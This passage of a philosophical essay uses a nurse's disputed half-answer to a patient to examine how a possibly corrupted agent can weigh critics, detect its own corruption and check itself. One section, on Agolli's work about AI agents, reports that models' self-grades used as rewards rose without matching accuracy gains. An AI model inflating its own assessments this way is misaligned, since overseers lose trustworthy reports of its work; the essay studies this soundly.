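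Still, rough weights may be much better than none. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that a large group of independent voters is, a priori, very unlikely to satisfy the theorem, but almost certain to satisfy it if their votes are suitably weighted. The weights have to be correlated with competence, but the correlation need not be perfect. Signs of who is likely to be right are therefore useful, even if nobody can turn them into exact percentages.

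### Reasons to discount an observer

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson could reasonably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what others think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past records. He begins with eyewitnesses, who are easier to assess because you can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good his eyesight is without having any opinion of your own about the crime.

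The nurse can ask the same about her colleagues. Suppose one of them heard the conversation while at the next bed, and the other two heard about it from the nurse in the staff room. The first can better judge what the patient thought the nurse meant. The other two depend on the nurse's account, so if she left something out, they will both make the same mistake.

It also matters who gains from a verdict. Suppose one colleague wants the nurse's job, and condemns 90 per cent of her wrong acts but also 60 per cent of her right ones. His disapproval divides the odds of R by only 1.5. His approval would multiply them by 0.4 / 0.1, or 4, which is more than a fair colleague's could. If the nurse is lenient with herself, as some of the experiments suggest people are, her approval of her own act also counts for less, and her disapproval would count for more. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*,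 considers cases in which any of the experts may be biased and we don't know which, and suspects that this is our usual situation.

Goldman doubts that we should simply go by the number of people who hold a view. In his example, a guru's slavish followers would repeat whatever he said, true or false, so a thousand of them add nothing to his opinion. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, agrees that going by numbers is often a bad idea, but denies that an opinion has to be independent to add anything. This seems right in the ward case. Suppose the two colleagues who heard about R from the first would agree with him 90 per cent of the time when he is right and 60 per cent of the time when he is wrong. They are influenced by him but filter out some of his mistakes, so each divides the odds of R by 1.5. The nurse would then be at 43 per cent, about midway between the answers for independent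 critics and for people who merely copy the first.

She should also consider who has said nothing. Suppose a student nurse overheard everything and kept quiet. If the student is right 70 per cent of the time, speaks up half the time when she disapproves, and never speaks up when she approves, she would stay silent 85 per cent of the time if R is true and 65 per cent of the time if it is false. Her silence therefore slightly favours the nurse, by a ratio of 1.3. On a ward where students get into trouble for criticising their seniors, the student would keep quiet whatever she thought, so her silence would not be evidence.

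### Combining reasons instead of verdicts

The nurse knows better than anyone what she was trying to do, though she may be mistaken about her motives. Her colleagues have less at stake in whether she did wrong. Neither advantage applies to every question about R, so giving each person's judgement a single weight is rather crude.

Suppose R is true if and only if three claims are all true: waiting would spare the patient serious harm, the nurse's answer did not deceive him, and the truth rule lets staff choose when to tell a patient. The nurse accepts all three. One colleague rejects only the claim about harm, another only the claim about deception, and the third only the claim about timing. Three of the four people therefore accept each claim, but all three colleagues reject R.

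According to the encyclopedia, a group in such a case can vote on the conclusion, or it can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows from them. Which method works better depends roughly on whether the members are better judges of the conclusion or of the premises. If the figures of 80 and 70 per cent held for each of the three claims, mistakes were independent, and each claim started at even odds, each would be about 90 per cent likely. The probability that all three are true would then be about 74 per cent, whereas the same four people's verdicts on R gave 24 per cent. The higher figure may be too favourable to the nurse, since a colleague might reject R partly because of something about the conversation that he can't put into words.

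Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three faults in a simple count of verdicts. It overcounts evidence that many people share, it gives the same weight to people with strong evidence and people with weak evidence, and it misses evidence that is useful only in combination. For example, suppose one colleague knows that the patient will telephone his daughter tonight, and another knows that the daughter will decide by morning whether to take a job abroad. Together these facts suggest that the patient had something to decide before the doctor arrived, though neither means much alone. That would weaken the nurse's argument that he lost nothing by waiting.

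If the four talk, they may put these facts together. Dietrich and Spiekermann find that discussion reliably reduces the second and third faults but can worsen the first, for example when some evidence is much easier to share than the rest. "He asked her a direct question" is quick to say, but the nurse will find it harder to explain what she has learned about this patient's fears over a week. After a discussion, the direct question may therefore influence everyone's verdict, while what she knows about his fears influences only her own.

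### Does agreement count if disagreement doesn't?

Suppose the nurse gave another patient a similar answer last month, and she felt surer of herself because all her colleagues approved. If she now says that their moral opinions are no evidence, she can't keep the confidence she gained from their approval.

Kuespert, in *Conciliating to Avoid Moral Scepticism*, argues for this symmetry on the ground that how much you trust someone's word should depend on how much you trusted her beforehand, not on whether she agrees with you. One objection is that a person who agrees with you for the same reason gives you no new reason, while a person who disagrees always seems to give you one. Kuespert replies that this compares different kinds of case, since someone on either side may offer a new reason or may only confirm or question how you have read the reasons you already have. Another objection is that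 agreement leaves your belief unchanged. Kuespert answers that this is because you expected agreement, and that it would be surprising if you had expected everyone to disagree.

Likelihood ratios partly support Kuespert. A colleague who approves of right acts more often than wrong ones must disapprove of right acts less often than wrong ones, so if his approval is evidence for R, his disapproval is evidence against it. But the two need not be equally strong. If he approves of 90 per cent of right acts and 60 per cent of wrong ones, his approval multiplies the odds of R by only 1.5, while his disapproval divides them by 4. The nurse should therefore give more weight to an easy-going colleague's objection than to his approval.

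In the published article (2023), Kuespert goes further and turns the argument against people who stand firm. Kuespert treats moral inquiry as something people do together, so much of our moral confidence needs agreement to justify it, and only those who yield to disagreement are entitled to rely on agreement. A steadfast person could reply that she never relied on agreement. She may be sure, without having asked anyone, that it is wrong to torment a patient for fun. That reply is less convincing about R, where she has much less to go on. Kuespert adds that suspending judgement need only be temporary, since more agreement can restore confidence. But the nurse would have little more reason for confidence if the ward came to agree only because the three critics left and the old manager hired their replacements.

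### When one person should outweigh three

To outweigh three independent colleagues who are each right 70 per cent of the time, the nurse would have to be right about 93 per cent of the time. Her odds of being right would have to exceed (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If they were each right 60 per cent of the time, 78 per cent would be enough. If they were all repeating one person's opinion, she would only have to be a better judge than that person.

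One dissenter's judgement should therefore sometimes prevail over everyone else's, perhaps more often than supporters of majority rule would expect. *Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) compares the probability that following the best judge is the optimal rule with the probability that majority voting is. Under its assumptions about how skill varies, following the best judge is far more likely to be optimal, especially on large panels. A group can apply this result only if it can identify its best judge, and on moral questions people tend to choose themselves.

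If the nurse had tested her predictions of what patients understood, and they had usually been correct, her colleagues should probably defer to her about what this patient understood. But she has no evidence that she is right 93 per cent of the time about how to weigh his fear against his false belief, so if her three critics reached their verdicts separately, she should give their combined judgement more weight than her own.

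## Can a corrupted agent discover its corruption?

The nurse has good reason to give her critics' combined judgement more weight than her own, but she used her own judgement to decide how good theirs is. If her old ward manager distorted her judgement, she may have misjudged her critics as well as R. A corrupted agent has to look for her corruption using the faculties it has damaged.

### Ignorance, bias, upbringing and manipulation

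People can make false moral judgements without being corrupted. A nurse who relies on a misfiled note in the chart is merely ignorant of a fact. If she sees the right note, she will correct herself, because her standards and reasoning are sound.

A biased nurse has sound standards but reasons badly in certain situations. If she dreads painful conversations, she may find excuses to stay silent when she would have to do the talking, yet see clearly that a colleague in her position ought to speak. The two verdicts conflict, so she has some chance of noticing her bias.

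Her upbringing may have distorted the standards themselves. Perhaps her family hid every illness from the person who had it, and she learned that saying nothing is kind. Nobody meant to mislead her. But she will apply the same standard to her colleagues' patients as to her own, so her verdicts will be consistent even if the standard is distorted.

Deliberate manipulation can leave the nurse with the same standard as unplanned influence, but a manipulator wanted that result and may want to protect it. A manager who trained nurses to keep quiet so that relatives wouldn't complain would have a motive to conceal this and to discredit anyone who objected. The nurse doesn't know whether her own manager trained her this way on purpose or simply liked a quiet ward.

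In Book 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that a person who lacks self-control knows he is doing wrong and tends to regret it, while an intemperate person stands by his choice and so sees nothing to repent of. He compares lack of self-control to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and wickedness to a continuous disease such as consumption. He concludes that "vice is unconscious of itself" and considers the intemperate person incurable.

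If Aristotle is correct, regret can warn only an agent whose standards are still sound. But elsewhere in the same work he describes bad people as full of regret, an apparent contradiction that Roochnik (2007) points out in *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious*. Perhaps few people are completely vicious, and most keep some better standard and can still feel troubled when they violate it. The nurse may have kept such a standard, since she would be ashamed to tell a patient an outright lie.

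In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1987) invents a more thoroughly corrupted agent, JoJo, whose father is a brutal dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, absorbs his values and becomes as cruel as he is. When JoJo asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

Wolf uses the case of JoJo to argue against the view that people are responsible for whatever they do out of values they truly endorse. JoJo endorses his cruelty, but Wolf thinks he is not responsible for it, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She calls this ability sanity. She bases her verdict on what she takes to be our untutored intuitions, but according to *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010), experimental data on those intuitions do not seem to support her. The nurse is easier to blame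 than JoJo, because she could have asked her patients and listened to her colleagues. Whether or not we blame JoJo, he is wrong about cruelty, and he won't discover this by examining his own values.

### Defending an answer one never gave

False standards probably wouldn't feel foreign to a corrupted agent when she tried to defend them. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports an experiment that gives evidence for this. The researchers asked 160 people in a park to fill in a survey of moral opinions by rating their agreement with twelve statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight terrorism.

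The survey was on a clipboard, and some of the statements on its first page were printed on a lightly glued slip of paper. When a participant folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed different statements underneath. If she had agreed that the state should be forbidden to read e-mail, her mark was now beside the statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three of her answers, two of which the trick had reversed.

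People caught slightly less than half of the reversals, usually saying that they must have misread the question, and 69 per cent missed at least one of the two. Many then argued for the position they had just rejected. Three raters read the transcripts without knowing people's original answers. They found that 53 per cent of the participants had argued for the opposite of their own view so clearly that all three raters agreed on which position they were defending.

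People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching the reversals. People did catch more reversals of statements they had rated strongly, but they still missed about a third when they had marked one end of the scale. Among politically active people, those who rated the current controversies caught more reversals on the spot than those who rated the general principles, perhaps because they were already involved in those debates.

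Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that other researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains, and that people may come to prefer the substituted option, at least for a few seconds. Hall and colleagues speculate that some of their participants would have kept the reversed opinions if nobody had explained the trick.

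None of these people were corrupt, and answering a survey in a park is very different from working on a ward for years. Many of the statements also have good arguments on both sides, so a person could defend either side without saying anything she thought absurd. Still, the participants fluently defended positions that came from a slip of paper. If the nurse can explain at length why a soothing half-answer is not deceptive, this shows that she is good at explaining, and she could probably explain it just as well if the manager had put the idea in her head.

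### The symmetry argument

The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. A sound agent can be sincere, confident and coherent, and may find nothing wrong when she examines herself.
2. A corrupted agent can be all of these things too, and may also find nothing wrong.
3. So these signs are about as probable in a corrupted agent as in a sound one, and their likelihood ratio is about 1.
4. So an agent who has only these signs to go on cannot tell from them whether she is sound or corrupted.

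The second step is only that a corrupted agent *can* match a sound one, while the third is that she usually will. Whether she will depends on the kind of corruption. Someone whose standards changed late in life may still have older judgements that clash with the new ones, and this incoherence would be a sign of the change. JoJo's father left him with no such older judgements. The argument is therefore strongest when corruption is thorough, and the nurse can't tell from the inside how thorough hers would be.

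A corrupted agent also has to judge the change by her new standards. If Wedgwood learned that he would one day admire torture, he would conclude that his moral sense was going to decay, but he would be judging by the standards he has now. Someone whose standards had already changed would think that she used to be squeamish and had since grown up.

Many people want to add a fifth step, that the sound agent is no more entitled to her conviction than the corrupted agent is. It needs a further argument, because it draws a conclusion about what the agent may believe from a claim about what the signs can show.

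### Being awake and being asleep

Bernard Williams rejected a similar inference about dreams. Someone who is dreaming usually can't tell that he is, and he might be just as sure that he is awake as someone who really is. Williams denied it follows that someone who is awake can't tell that he is awake. The dreamer's failure is part of the condition he is in, and the person who is awake is not in that condition. Similarly, a sober man doesn't have to wonder whether he is drunk just because a man who is dead drunk may be unable to tell.

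Timothy Williamson included this idea in a general theory of knowledge. He holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows. If a sound agent knows that an act is cruel, she has that fact as evidence, while a corrupted agent who believes something false has no such fact, however similar things seem to them. So the corrupted agent has much worse evidence than the sound one but fails to notice it.

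A nurse might learn what deception is from patients who complained to her about it. She sees that telling a sick man "The scan was clear" would deceive him, even if it helped him sleep. To another nurse, whose manager trained her thoroughly, it seems just as clear that it would not. On Williamson's view, the first nurse may simply know that she is right, while the second does not.

The opposing view is that both nurses are equally justified, because each believes what seems true to her after careful thought and neither has any sign that something is wrong. Huemer would agree, since he thinks a brain in a vat can be as rational as we are. People who hold this view can still say that only one nurse is correct. They think the other is mistaken but reasonable, like a traveller who follows a map that somebody has secretly altered.

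The two views differ mainly over what to call the corrupted agent, and neither requires the sound agent to give up her belief. On the first view, she has knowledge that her corrupted counterpart lacks. The second view counts her counterpart as justified too, but this doesn't make the sound agent any less justified. So the fifth step of the argument does not follow. The nurse upstairs doesn't have to stop believing that a lie about a scan is deceptive merely because somebody else could be just as sure of the opposite.

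But the nurse can't use Williams's point to find out whether she is the sound nurse or the corrupted one, because the corrupted nurse could also say, "I'm awake and you're dreaming," and mean it. The point supports the confidence of people who are in fact sound, but they can't use it to test whether they are. It also supports their confidence less once they have a particular reason for doubt. A sober man needn't wonder whether he is drunk, but he should if three friends take away his car keys.

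### Having had a different childhood

Almost anyone can find a general reason to doubt their own moral judgement. Sher (2001), in *But I Could Be Wrong*, starts from the fact that a person with a sufficiently different upbringing would almost certainly have different moral beliefs and different habits of moral judgement. If the nurse had grown up in her colleague's family, she too might think that half-answers are deceptive. Sher thinks this contingency, together with disagreement among thoughtful people, seriously challenges the authority of our moral judgements.

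He admits that the same could be said of factual beliefs, but he thinks they are in less danger. Thoughtful people seldom disagree about them merely because they weigh the same evidence differently. Where people do disagree in that way, as they do about why poverty passes from parents to children, he thinks both sides should be tentative. But if he had grown up in a society that blamed diseases on spirits, he would have believed in the spirits. This doesn't worry him, because he can see why his own background is better for judging what causes disease.

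Sher also mentions children who learn arithmetic by rote. They would have believed different sums if the teacher had taught them different ones, and nobody has told them why these are correct. But the teacher chose these sums because there are good reasons to accept them. A belief can therefore seem to have been acquired by accident and still be likely to be true, as long as some step in its history depended on whether it was true.

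The nurse can therefore ask whether her manager would have taught her the same thing if it had been false. This is a better question than whether she would think differently if she'd had another manager, because she almost certainly would. A manager who praised nurses after finding out what their patients had understood would be like the arithmetic teacher. One who praised them because the ward was quiet would have praised silence whether or not it deceived anybody, so her teaching is no evidence in favour of silence.

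Katia Vavova draws a similar line in a later article on irrelevant influences. She thinks people must revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Learning that something other than the evidence helped shape the belief only sometimes gives them such a reason. The bare possibility of corruption never does, because it applies to every belief.

To check her judgement independently, the nurse should set aside her disputed ideas about silence and deception, but not all her moral beliefs. If she set them all aside, she would have no grounds for thinking that the manager had led her away from the truth rather than towards it.

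Some philosophers argue that our moral beliefs are probably wrong, whatever our particular history. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, sets out this argument to resist it. If *n* people all disagree and none is better placed to know the truth, each has at best a one in *n* chance of being right. Sharon Street's argument about evolution is similar, since evolution could have given people any of a vast number of moral outlooks, nearly all of them false if there is one moral truth.

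Dogramaci replies that there is a lottery only if the creatures with those other outlooks really disagree with us. On some influential theories of meaning, a community's words tend to refer to whatever its members mostly apply them to. Creatures who seem to praise the killing of infants might then be using a different concept from our "praiseworthy", and we could both be speaking the truth.

A corrupted nurse can't take much comfort from this reply, even if it works for distant creatures. Dogramaci himself finds it obvious that he disagrees with his colleagues. The nurse learned the word "deception" long before she met the manager, and she means the same thing by it as her patients do. A few years of praise for quiet wards could make her misapply the word without changing what she means by it.

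### Evidence of a drug

David Christensen's *Disagreement, Drugs, etc* (2016) describes Carmen, who has much more specific evidence against herself. A reliable source tells her two things about a party. Karla went if and only if Kayla did not, and either Kayla went or the twins Layla and Lola both did. Carmen works out that if Layla stayed away, so did Karla. Her reasoning is flawless, since without Layla the twins can't both have gone, so Kayla went, and therefore Karla didn't.

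Carmen now learns that somebody slipped her a drug before she started. It makes people reach wrong conclusions in 20 per cent of problems like this one, though they feel clear-headed. She has taken the drug before and has a long record of such mistakes. Christensen thinks she should lower her confidence to about 80 per cent.

Her argument about the party is still valid, but under Independence she can't use it to show that the drug didn't affect her this time. Instead, she should ask how likely the conclusion is, given only that someone on this drug has become very confident of it.

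Carmen's position differs from yours or mine in that she has been told somebody drugged her this morning. The same could have happened to any of us, but we rightly ignore the possibility.

Evidence of this kind can move a person's confidence away from 50 per cent as well as towards it. Christensen imagines a forecaster planning a picnic who thinks rain 60 per cent likely tomorrow, and who then learns that wishful thinking often distorts her forecasts. She should become *more* confident of rain, because her hopes have probably made her underestimate it. If the nurse found out that her manager's training made people too ready to keep quiet, she would know the direction of her bias. She should then become less confident of R, but she would have no reason to doubt her past decisions to speak.

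### A puzzle about planning

Miriam Schoenfield's *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* shows that this sensible-looking advice is hard to fit into the usual theory of evidence. Its example is a pilot much like Aisha. The pilot at first thinks it 50 per cent likely that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. She becomes confident of it after reading the dials, but then ground control warns her that she has been short of oxygen. Many philosophers think that she should go back to about 50 per cent.

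But before take-off, the pilot could have judged how likely the plane was to reach Los Angeles given certain readings on the dials. The state of her brain during the flight would have made no difference to that judgement, because a shortage of oxygen in the cockpit doesn't change how far a given amount of fuel will carry a plane. On the standard Bayesian account, her confidence when she sees those readings in flight should match her earlier judgement, so she should ignore ground control.

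This problem doesn't arise with the senses. Suppose a wall looks red to you, and you then learn that your colour vision is no better than chance in this light. You could have said beforehand that if your vision were this faulty, a red appearance would tell you nothing about the wall. You are treating your eyes as an instrument, and when you learn that an instrument is useless, you go back to what you believed before you read it. If you were already 80 per cent sure that the wall was red, you go back to 80 per cent, not 50.

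Schoenfield argues that treating reasoning as an instrument in the same way can't coherently lead to the verdict about the pilot if the pilot's uncertainty is about what it would be *rational* to believe on her evidence. Schoenfield suggests still treating reasoning as an instrument but giving up the idea that the uncertainty in these cases is about rationality.

The puzzle is a real problem for the theory, but I don't think it entitles the nurse to ignore a warning. On her first day at the hospital, she could have planned to judge every case by the patient and the rules, whatever her future managers might be like. That would be an excellent plan for someone certain to carry it out correctly. But a corrupted nurse would carry it out badly while believing she was following it exactly, so anyone who thinks they may become corrupted also needs a plan for that.

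### Learning that one is usually wrong

An agent could get worse news than Carmen did. Suppose the nurse learned that she is wrong more often than right on questions like R. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that nobody can reasonably believe this about herself while keeping her opinions on those questions.

Their argument relies on the rules of probability. If the nurse is 80 per cent confident of R, and her degrees of confidence obey those rules, she must think R only 20 per cent likely to be false. Her opinion is mistaken if and only if R is false, so if she knows what her opinion is, she can think it no more than 20 per cent likely to be mistaken. She can't consistently also think it is probably wrong because her opinions on such matters usually are. Egan and Elga think she should give up the opinion.

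This is why they think the man who tends to take the wrong road, even after reconsidering, can only suspend judgement. The picnicking forecaster may be able to correct her estimate, because the wishful thinking that affects it at first needn't affect the correction she makes after learning about it.

A corrupted nurse could be in either position. If the manager only left her with a habit of keeping quiet, she can correct for it, as she would for a watch that runs ten minutes slow. But if the manager also taught her to regard blunt people as cruel, she will feel that she is being cruel whenever she tries to correct herself, and will undo the correction. In that case she should not rely on her corrections, and should suspend judgement about R until she has some other basis for judging it.

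### How much a clash can show

A corrupted agent is unlikely to learn directly that it is corrupted. More probably, it will notice that it keeps disagreeing with people whose judgement seems good. We can use some invented figures to work out how strong this evidence of corruption would be.

Suppose 5 per cent of nurses are corrupted in the way she fears. A corrupted nurse clashes with sound critics in 70 per cent of the cases they discuss, and a sound nurse does so in 10 per cent, because sound people also make mistakes. A clash is therefore seven times as likely if she is corrupted. Before any clash, the odds that she is corrupted are 1 to 19. One clash with a sound critic raises them to 7 to 19, a probability of 27 per cent. She is still probably sound, but she should be far more worried than before.

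After a second, independent clash the odds are 49 to 19, a probability of 72 per cent. Agreement lowers the odds, but less strongly. If she had started at 5 per cent and the first critic had agreed with her, she would be at about 2 per cent.

The three colleagues' objections to what the nurse did are not independent, because they all concern R. If she counted them as three independent clashes, she would put the probability of corruption at 95 per cent. But a sound nurse who had made one honest mistake about R would face the same three objections, so together they may be little more evidence of corruption than a single clash. To learn about her standards in general, she would need clashes over different patients, with different questions at stake.

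She also has to distinguish the 27 per cent chance that she is corrupted from the chance that R is false. R may be false even if she isn't corrupted, and it may be true even if she is, because people with bad standards sometimes reach the right answer.

### When the agent picks the critics

The calculation holds only if the critics are sound, and the nurse will tend to decide for herself which ones are. If the manager taught her to think of strict colleagues as heartless, she will take her doubts to gentle ones, who had the same manager and may have been corrupted in the same way.

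Suppose that a sound nurse always chooses sound critics, who clash with her in 10 per cent of cases, and that like-minded critics clash with a corrupted nurse equally rarely. The table shows how much a nurse could then learn from a clash about whether she is corrupted, depending on how often a corrupted nurse would choose a like-minded critic instead of a sound one.

| How often a corrupted nurse picks a like-minded critic | How often she meets a clash | Probability of corruption after one clash | After two independent clashes |
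|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70 per cent | 27 per cent | 72 per cent |
| Half the time | 40 per cent | 17 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Nine times in ten | 16 per cent | 8 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Always | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 5 per cent |

In the last row, she learns nothing from her critics. Even if she consults them faithfully and takes every objection seriously, she remains exactly as likely to be corrupted as she was at the start. She would learn nothing from their agreement either, though it would feel like support.

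The nurse can also choose her critics badly after hearing them. If she listens to everybody and then decides that those who objected aren't the sort of people whose opinion counts, she is left with the same critics as a nurse who never asked the objectors.

A sound agent can also wrongly conclude that it is corrupt. Suppose the nurse is sound and the manager trained her three colleagues instead. She might then clash with them in 70 per cent of cases, and if she took them for sound critics, she would soon be convinced that she was corrupt. Repeated clashes are good evidence that somebody's standards are wrong. To find out whose, she needs critics whose standards come from a different source than hers or her colleagues', and a way of choosing them that doesn't depend on her own taste. This is one reason to have outside review.

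### Making the verdict and the review agree

Without outside critics, the nurse may hope to find corruption by checking her own verdicts for conflicts. If she does something and on reflection disapproves of it, either her original judgement or her later one must be wrong. When the conflicts disappear, it is natural to think she has improved.

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that this is a mistake in the case of artificial agents. An *epistemically akratic* agent believes something while judging that belief unjustified. Agolli describes an AI agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations of this kind are usually defective. The warning is misleading in this case, but the part of the agent that judges its own conclusions accepts it. The agent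 still keeps its conclusion.

Designers may want to remove such conflicts between an agent's conclusions and its self-assessment. They could make the agent drop any conclusion that its self-assessment rejects, which Agolli calls the *veto*. They could make the self-assessment approve whatever the agent concludes, which he calls the *echo*. Or they could reward the agent during training whenever its conclusion and self-assessment agree, and let training determine which one changes.

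Agolli uses an invented example to show that the veto can do damage even when the self-assessment is very reliable. In a thousand cases that have drawn a warning, 900 of the agent's conclusions come from bad reasoning and 100 from good. The agent has an internal signal that its self-assessment can't use. The signal is present in 95 of the 100 good cases and only 45 of the 900 bad ones. The agent keeps the 140 conclusions that have the signal and drops the rest.

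The self-assessment uses a different clue and is correct in 920 of the thousand cases. But the veto would affect only the 101 conclusions that the agent keeps and the self-assessment rejects. Of these, 57 are good, so the veto would remove more good conclusions than bad ones. If the agent scores a point for each good conclusion it keeps and loses one for each bad one, the veto lowers its score from 50 to 37.

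The echo can be equally harmful. In Agolli's other example, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two ledger entries share a number. Numbers in that ledger often repeat, so the agent's self-assessment is right that the conclusion is unjustified. An echo would remove that correct assessment and leave the mistake in place. The two agents look alike from the outside because each keeps a conclusion that it judges unjustified, but one has a good conclusion and a mistaken self-assessment, and the other has the reverse. A designer therefore can't tell from the conflict alone which to change, and rewarding agreement can produce it by making either one worse.

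Agolli cites some evidence that both kinds of damage happen. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models which reviewed their answers without outside feedback changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than they fixed wrong ones. Africa and Ting found in 2025 that when models' own grades determined their rewards, the grades rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Neither team trained a model to make its beliefs and self-assessments agree, and Agolli doesn't claim that any existing system has the hidden signal in his example. His argument is also about conclusions in general, not moral ones specifically.

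The logical point still applies to the nurse, because it requires only two judgements that can each go wrong. In her first year on the ward, she felt uneasy on the way home after giving a patient a soothing half-answer. She may no longer feel uneasy because she has stopped giving half-answers, or because the manager has taught her not to mind them. Her conscience would be easy in both cases, so to find out which is true, she would have to compare what she tells patients now with what she told them then.

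## Which checks can an agent carry out, and when should it act?

The nurse can usefully check herself by comparing what she tells patients now with what she told them years ago, because the result could go against her. A check she would pass whether or not R is true can't help her, however carefully she does it.

She needn't check the two rules, since nobody on the ward disputes them. But even a secure rule can be misapplied. Nguyen (2011) gives an example in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*. It may be self-evident that three inches is longer than two, but someone who judges by eye that one flower is about three inches long and another about two could still be wrong about which is longer. The nurse judges R in much the same way.

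### Changing places

She can, on her own, write down the principle behind her act and ask whether she would accept it for everybody. The British philosopher R. M. Hare thought that anyone who makes a moral judgement commits himself to a principle of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes his example, in which A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put their debtors in prison. If B just decides to imprison A, there may be no argument to make against him. But if B says that he *ought* to do it, he accepts that creditors who can't get their money otherwise should imprison their debtors, so C should imprison B. Even if B owes nobody anything, he has to accept that he should go to prison if he is ever in A's situation.

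The nurse can pass the first half of this test too easily. Hare distinguished universal principles, which mention no particular individuals, from general ones, which cover a wide range of cases. "Nurses may put off bad news at night when no doctor is on the ward" is universal but so narrow that it fits few cases besides hers. By universalising, she can find out whether she is making an exception for herself, but not whether she wrote the principle to suit what she had already done.

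Changing places with the patient is harder to do well. The nurse imagines herself in his bed and finds that she would rather sleep. A colleague does the same and finds that he would want to know. Both have relied on their own preferences instead of the patient's. In Hare's later version of the argument, the nurse has to give the patient's preferences the weight they would have if they were hers. She therefore has to find out what the patient wants, which she can't do by imagining.

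Hare described one kind of person who passes, the *fanatic*, who is so devoted to an ideal, such as that debtors deserve a hard time, that he would accept prison if he were the debtor. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Hare conceded that the argument does not work against such a man. He later tried to solve this problem by treating ideals as one more kind of preference, which count for more only if more people have them or feel them more strongly. A fanatic who puts his ideal above other people's stronger desires is then a sort of egoist. Hare thought it possible but improbable that anyone would really rather go to prison than see debtors treated leniently, and he believed that most fanatics fail to take their own interests seriously enough.

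This reply turns the test into a form of utilitarianism, in which the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Many philosophers doubted that just making moral judgements could commit a person to utilitarianism. A colleague on the ward who thinks that patients must be able to trust nurses, whatever this patient would prefer, has no reason to accept the revised test. The earlier version doesn't help against corruption, because if the manager taught the nurse that frightened people are always better off not knowing, she will sincerely want the same silence when she is ill.

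### Seeing the act as somebody else's

In the Bible, King David sleeps with a married woman and has her husband killed. The prophet Nathan then tells David about a rich man who took a poor man's only lamb to feed a guest. David is furious and says that the rich man must die, and Nathan answers, "Thou art the man." In his eighteenth-century sermon *Upon Self-Deceit*, Joseph Butler points out that David had apparently felt no remorse for almost a year. David's anger at the rich man shows that his standards were sound, but he had not applied them to himself.

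The nurse can tell herself a story like Nathan's. She can imagine that another nurse, preferably one she doesn't much like, gave the same answer to another patient, and ask herself what she would have thought of that answer. This could expose the leniency that participants showed towards themselves in some of the experiments.

Butler expected people to deceive themselves most about duties with no fixed limits. It is fairly clear what counts as theft, but nobody can say exactly where strictness ends and oppression begins, so each person has room to decide in his own favour. The nurse has the same room when deciding what counts as "serious harm". Butler also thought that people with something to protect look for reasons to excuse an act to themselves instead of trying to find out whether it is right, so further thought hardly helps them.

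Butler therefore recommends asking instead what an enemy who knew you well would accuse you of if he wanted to ruin your reputation, and which accusation people would most readily believe. He thinks almost anyone could answer at once. The accusation may be false, and he asks only that you look hard at that part of your conduct. The nurse's enemy would probably accuse her of avoiding painful conversations.

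Butler is optimistic that self-deceivers would usually find something if they looked. He compares them to people who are using up their fortunes and never look at their accounts because they already know roughly what they would see. The comparison fits a nurse who dreads giving bad news, but not one whose standards have changed. Butler partly concedes this when he says that a strong passion can also distort a man's judgement of others, so that a covetous man may approve of covetousness in his neighbour. Such a man might side with the owner of the flocks in Nathan's story.

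In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith describes people examining their conduct by trying to see it as an impartial spectator would. He recognized that selfish passions can lead this imagined spectator, "the man within the breast", to give a report that the facts don't justify, even when a real spectator is nearby. Smith says we examine our conduct both before we act, when we are eager to act, and afterwards, when we are calmer but turn away from whatever might make us think badly of ourselves. He says that lifting the veil of self-delusion takes as much boldness as operating on one's own body, in a passage reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith and our Propensity to Deceive rather than to Think ill*.

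If neither occasion is a good one, the nurse could look for a verdict she gave before either, when she had nothing to gain. Smith similarly thought that people protect themselves by forming general rules from what they approve and condemn in others, and then holding themselves to those rules. A written record is better than a memory, since she may wrongly remember always having thought what she thinks now. She might find an old note about another nurse's half-answer, or a comment she made on a training exercise. If the earlier verdict conflicts with her present one and the cases are alike, one of the two is wrong, and she had less reason to be biased when she gave the earlier one.

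This check can also expose corruption if the old verdict predates it. It won't convince a nurse who reads the note and decides she used to be naive. And if her family taught her in childhood that silence is kind, she may have no earlier verdicts.

### Was anyone in a fit state to judge?

John Rawls's article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) suggests looking at the judge and the circumstances instead of the verdict. Rawls wanted to collect moral judgements that were good enough to test ethical principles against, much as scientists test theories against observations. He began by describing a *competent judge*, who has at least average intelligence and the knowledge of the world that ordinarily goes with it. She looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She also has a sympathetic understanding of the interests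 at stake. Rawls left her moral principles out of the description, because otherwise he could have made any principle pass by counting only its supporters as competent.

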